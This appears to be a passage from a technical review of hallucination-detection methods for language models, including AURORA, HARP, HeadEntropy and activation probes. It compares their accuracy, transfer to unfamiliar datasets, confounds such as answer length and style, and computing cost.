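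As long as B is zero, the second term vanishes, leaving the ordinary gradient of W passed through a random projection. The method subtracts a multiple of δW from the current matrix W to get G, the weights after the hypothetical step, and then compares G with W in two ways.

The first comparison takes the cosine similarity between each row of W and the same row of G, then computes the skewness of these values, a measure of how lopsided they are. Skewness is the average cubed deviation from the mean, in units of the standard deviation. Suppose the update turns one row of a five-row matrix and leaves the others unchanged, giving similarities of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0.90. The mean is 0.98, the standard deviation is 0.04 and the skewness is −1.5. If the similarities were spread evenly around their mean, the skewness would be 0. The paper associates a few strongly turned rows with positive skewness,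 but its formula gives a negative value. The classifier can learn either sign. The method repeats the calculation for columns.

The second comparison measures rotation. Singular value decomposition splits W into pairs of input and output directions, each with a strength. When written in the old directions, the updated matrix stays diagonal if the update changes only the strengths, but gains off-diagonal entries if it mixes the directions. The rotation ratio is the size of these entries divided by the size of the whole matrix. For example, strengths of 2 and 1 with two off-diagonal entries of 0.1 give a ratio of √0.02/√5.02, or 0.063. In practice the ratios are below about 0.002.

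A network with 16 layers of 4,096 units, or about 250 million weights, learns to separate true answers from false ones using these measurements on 8,000 examples.

The rotation ratio is nearly a gradient norm. The updates are so small that the denominator hardly changes, so doubling the gradient almost doubles the ratio. An answer can therefore have a high ratio simply because the model assigns it a low probability, and computing that probability takes only a forward pass. Skewness, the more original of the two measurements, does not depend on the size of the gradient in this way, since doubling a small update increases every row's movement in proportion.

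### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar datasets

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on four language models and four datasets (HaluEval, HotpotQA, TriviaQA and SQuAD). They mainly compared it with HARP, a method without gradients that applies singular value decomposition to the model's output layer and reads the activations along some of the resulting directions. They measured balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracy on true answers and the accuracy on false ones, so random guessing gives 50%.

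When the training and test examples came from the same dataset, AURORA averaged between 94.0% and 96.9%, depending on the model, and HARP between 95.3% and 97.0%. HARP was slightly ahead on all four models, so gradients gave no advantage here.

The case for AURORA depends on how well it transfers to other datasets. The paper's averages include the training dataset, which raises them. The next table excludes that dataset and gives the mean balanced accuracy, in percent, on the other three.

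| Trained on | Llama 3 8B, HARP | Llama 3 8B, AURORA | Qwen3 8B, HARP | Qwen3 8B, AURORA | Ministral 3 8B, HARP | Ministral 3 8B, AURORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 56.5 | 75.0 | 75.5 | 80.1 | 62.7 | 82.3 |
| HotpotQA | 74.3 | 72.2 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 78.8 | 78.2 |
| TriviaQA | 71.3 | 72.6 | 75.9 | 80.1 | 77.5 | 78.2 |
| SQuAD | 73.0 | 75.4 | 91.1 | 85.8 | 81.3 | 83.3 |

AURORA did better in nine of these twelve comparisons, and on the fourth model, Gemma 3 12B, it did better with every training dataset. The large gains came from training on HaluEval. With the other training datasets, the two methods were usually within a few points of each other.

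The choice of thresholds put AURORA at a disadvantage. It classified an answer as false whenever its classifier gave a probability above 0.5, while the baselines generally used whichever threshold gave the best result. This matters most on new datasets, where a detector's scores may all shift up or down. The thresholds therefore probably don't explain AURORA's lead on new datasets, but they might partly explain its small deficit on familiar ones. Other choices helped AURORA. Zhang and colleagues chose the number of singular directions by looking at accuracy on the same four test sets, and considered the same accuracy when choosing the size of the classifier.

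They also removed one measurement at a time, using Gemma 3 12B trained on HaluEval. The second column is the average over all four datasets, including HaluEval.

| Measurements used | HaluEval | Four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| All | 98.1% | 89.1% |
| Column skewness only | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Rotation ratio only | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| Row skewness only | 96.1% | 82.7% |
| All except rotation ratio | 98.1% | 88.0% |
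| All except column skewness | 96.6% | 85.6% |

Any one of the three is nearly enough on HaluEval, and combining them helps mainly with transfer. The rotation ratio adds about one point there. Each figure is the best test-set result over five rounds of training, so differences of about a point mean little.

### The origin of AURORA's false answers

A detector of a model's mistakes should be trained on mistakes that model made. Zhang and colleagues instead used the true and false answers supplied with HaluEval for all the models. The gradient therefore describes how a model responds to a false answer in its input, which may be one it would never have produced. A model's own confident errors are harder to detect because the model assigns them high probability. The paper does not explain how the false answers in the other three datasets were produced.

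Some of its results suggest that the detectors partly recognise how the false answers were made. With Llama 3 8B, AURORA trained on HotpotQA scored 96.7% on TriviaQA but 56.3% on HaluEval and 63.8% on SQuAD. When trained on TriviaQA, it scored 94.5% on HotpotQA and again much lower on the other two. HARP also transferred well between HotpotQA and TriviaQA but much less well to the other two. HotpotQA questions require combining several facts, while TriviaQA questions ask for single facts, so almost perfect transfer between them is odd unless their false answers share some feature, such as length or style.

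The results for different model sizes also suggest that the detector does not depend on a conflict between the answer and the model's knowledge. On familiar data, it reached 95.7% with a model of 0.8 billion parameters and 96.9% with one of 70 billion. The larger model must know far more facts, so one would expect a wider gap if the detector depended on such a conflict. The gap was wider, however, when the results were averaged over four datasets, with 76.8% for the smaller model and 83.0% for the larger.

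A classifier given only the text of the answers would show how much of this comes from style, but the paper's baselines do not include one. They also omit the raw probability of the answer.

### Comparing outputs with and without the prompt

Some false answers arise because a model ignores the text it was given, for example when it summarises an article and adds something from memory. *Embedding and Gradient Say Wrong* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a detector suited to this case. According to *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a survey by Alansari and Luqman (2025), the method compares the model's output with and without the prompt. A Taylor expansion approximates the difference, and a small classifier uses the resulting terms to decide whether the output is false.

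If removing the prompt hardly changes the output, the model was probably not relying on the prompt. The first term of the expansion has the same form as attribution patching and the same weakness with large changes, such as removing a whole prompt. Running the model with and without the prompt and measuring the difference in outputs directly takes two forward passes and no backward pass, so it is the natural baseline for the method. Comparing outputs with and without the prompt is less relevant to a trivia question, where a false answer can depend on the prompt just as much as a true one.

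*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* uses a different expansion to look for confident errors. It measures how much the gradient changes when noise ε is added to the question's embeddings. For small noise, this change is roughly Hε, where H is a matrix of second derivatives, so it estimates curvature. A confident answer can have a small gradient but large curvature nearby. The method depends on this being more common for false answers than for true ones.

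### HeadEntropy, a gradient argument without a gradient

Gradients can also motivate a score that requires no backward pass. In *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026) start from the idea that the attention patterns behind well-learned facts stabilize during training, so further training would barely change them. An answer that relies on patterns that have not stabilized should be less reliable.

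The derivatives of an attention head's weights p with respect to its scores form a matrix, diag(p) − ppᵀ. The sum of its diagonal entries, called the trace, measures how easily the pattern would shift:

trace = Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = 1 − Σᵢ pᵢ²

The trace is 0.06 for a head that puts weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 on four positions, and 0.75 for a head that splits its weight evenly among them. The HeadEntropy score averages the trace over the heads and positions, and a high score predicts a wrong answer. Because the score depends only on the attention weights, it needs only a forward pass and adds less than 1% overhead to running the model.

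To test the underlying idea, Ostmeier and colleagues measured the trace at five checkpoints of a small language model, using 1,000 TriviaQA questions. For each pair of consecutive checkpoints, they selected the 10% of questions whose correct answers had gained the most probability. The trace on these questions fell relative to the others at every step, but only by about 0.0035 on a scale from 0 to 1. This links learning to sharper attention, but it doesn't show that sharp attention comes from having learned something true. A saturated softmax also has small derivatives whatever it attends to. Ostmeier and colleagues acknowledge that they don't measure the actual gradient that reaches each head, which determines how far training would move it.

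They then used the score to predict whether five models had answered correctly. The table gives AUROCs for methods that need no training. The attention score is an existing statistic of the attention weights, and token entropy measures the spread of the output probabilities.

| Dataset | HeadEntropy | Attention score | Confidence stated in words | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.693 | 0.659 | 0.657 | 0.609 |
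| HotpotQA | 0.668 | 0.616 | 0.621 | 0.657 |
| MedMCQA (medical exams) | 0.806 | 0.721 | 0.689 | 0.684 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 0.632 | 0.549 | 0.619 | 0.578 |
| MATH | 0.879 | 0.882 | 0.688 | 0.700 |
| Average | 0.736 | 0.685 | 0.655 | 0.646 |

HeadEntropy had the best average, and its direction was fixed in advance, unlike the gradient norm's. A probe trained on the traces of the individual heads reached 0.867 on familiar datasets, nearly the same as a probe on hidden states (0.868). On unfamiliar datasets, the probe trained on head traces was no longer better than the plain average.

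Ostmeier and colleagues also report that the plain average matched a hidden-state probe transferred from another dataset, which scored 0.739. But they also report that transfer lowers that probe's score by 0.299, which would take it from 0.868 to about 0.57. The two figures seem inconsistent, so it is unclear how HeadEntropy compares with transferred probes.

Length may explain part of the results. Attention split evenly over n positions has a trace of 1 − 1/n, so longer texts tend to score higher. The models could generate at most 768 tokens, and the researchers removed answers cut off at this limit from the training data but not from the test data. Such answers are long and almost certainly wrong, because they break off before the conclusion. The score did best on MATH and MedMCQA, where models reason at length, and it did better on models that write out their reasoning (0.80 to 0.82) than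 on Llama 3.1 8B, which does not. A baseline that used only response length would show how much length matters.

### Reasoning models and repeated answers

Long chains of reasoning give a detector more evidence, because an error can appear in the reasoning before it reaches the answer. There is less evidence about gradient-based detection on such tasks than on trivia. AURORA scored 0.79 and 0.77 with two models on a dataset of mathematical solutions. HeadEntropy scored higher on reasoning models, but it does not compute gradients.

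Linear probes on activations are the best comparison for gradient-based detectors. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained such probes on the hidden states of models that had written out solutions to math problems. For Qwen2.5-3B, a probe trained on 100 problems had an AUROC of 0.95 on 200 others, compared with 0.68 for the probability of the text and 0.82 for agreement among five sampled solutions. The probe reached 0.85 on a reasoning model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. A gradient-based detector for reasoning would have to beat these figures to justify the extra computation of a backward pass.

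Yuan and colleagues also checked whether the probe only recognised hard problems. They generated five solutions to each of 50 problems and compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. For Qwen2.5-3B, the average error score was 0.48 for wrong solutions and 0.28 for right ones, so the probe detected something about the solution itself. For the reasoning model, right solutions scored slightly higher than wrong ones, but only 14 problems were usable and the difference was not statistically significant. The 0.85 for that model may therefore reflect how hard the problems were.

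The same check would be informative for gradient detectors. Grad Detect would fail it because its score is the same for every answer to a question. AURORA could pass because its gradient depends on the answer. The check would also remove many of the style differences between true and false answers, because one model would have written both.

A shared benchmark would help too, since the figures here for Grad Detect, AURORA and HeadEntropy come from the papers that introduced them. *OpenHalDet* (2026) compares detectors based on text, probabilities or internal states across many tasks. Its results vary widely. In one set of tests, a detector that checks an answer against other sampled answers scored 92.0 on one task and 52.6 on another. A good result on a few datasets is therefore weak evidence of general reliability.

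### Access, labels and cost

Grad Detect, AURORA and the method of Hu and colleagues need the model's weights to compute gradients, and HeadEntropy needs its attention patterns. Someone who uses a model only through a company's online service therefore can't run any of these methods, although the company could.

The trained detectors also need a separate set of answers labelled as true or false for each model, because gradients from models with different weights are not directly comparable. A developer with such labels can also train a probe on activations, which takes very little data. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that 160 labelled questions were enough to train a robust probe, and that 2,560 worked as well as the full set of nearly 50,000.

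The methods also differ in computing time. On a model with 3 billion parameters, Kamat and colleagues measured 92 milliseconds per question for Grad Detect with all layers and 68 with the last five, compared with 45 for an ordinary forward pass and 450 for semantic entropy. Elsewhere they state that 1,000 questions take two to four hours on a model of this size and the same type of processor, or 7 to 14 seconds each. The longer time may include both fixed responses and handling the reference gradients. AURORA took almost 11 hours to decompose the weight matrices at the recommended setting, but the decomposition can be reused as long as the weights stay the same.
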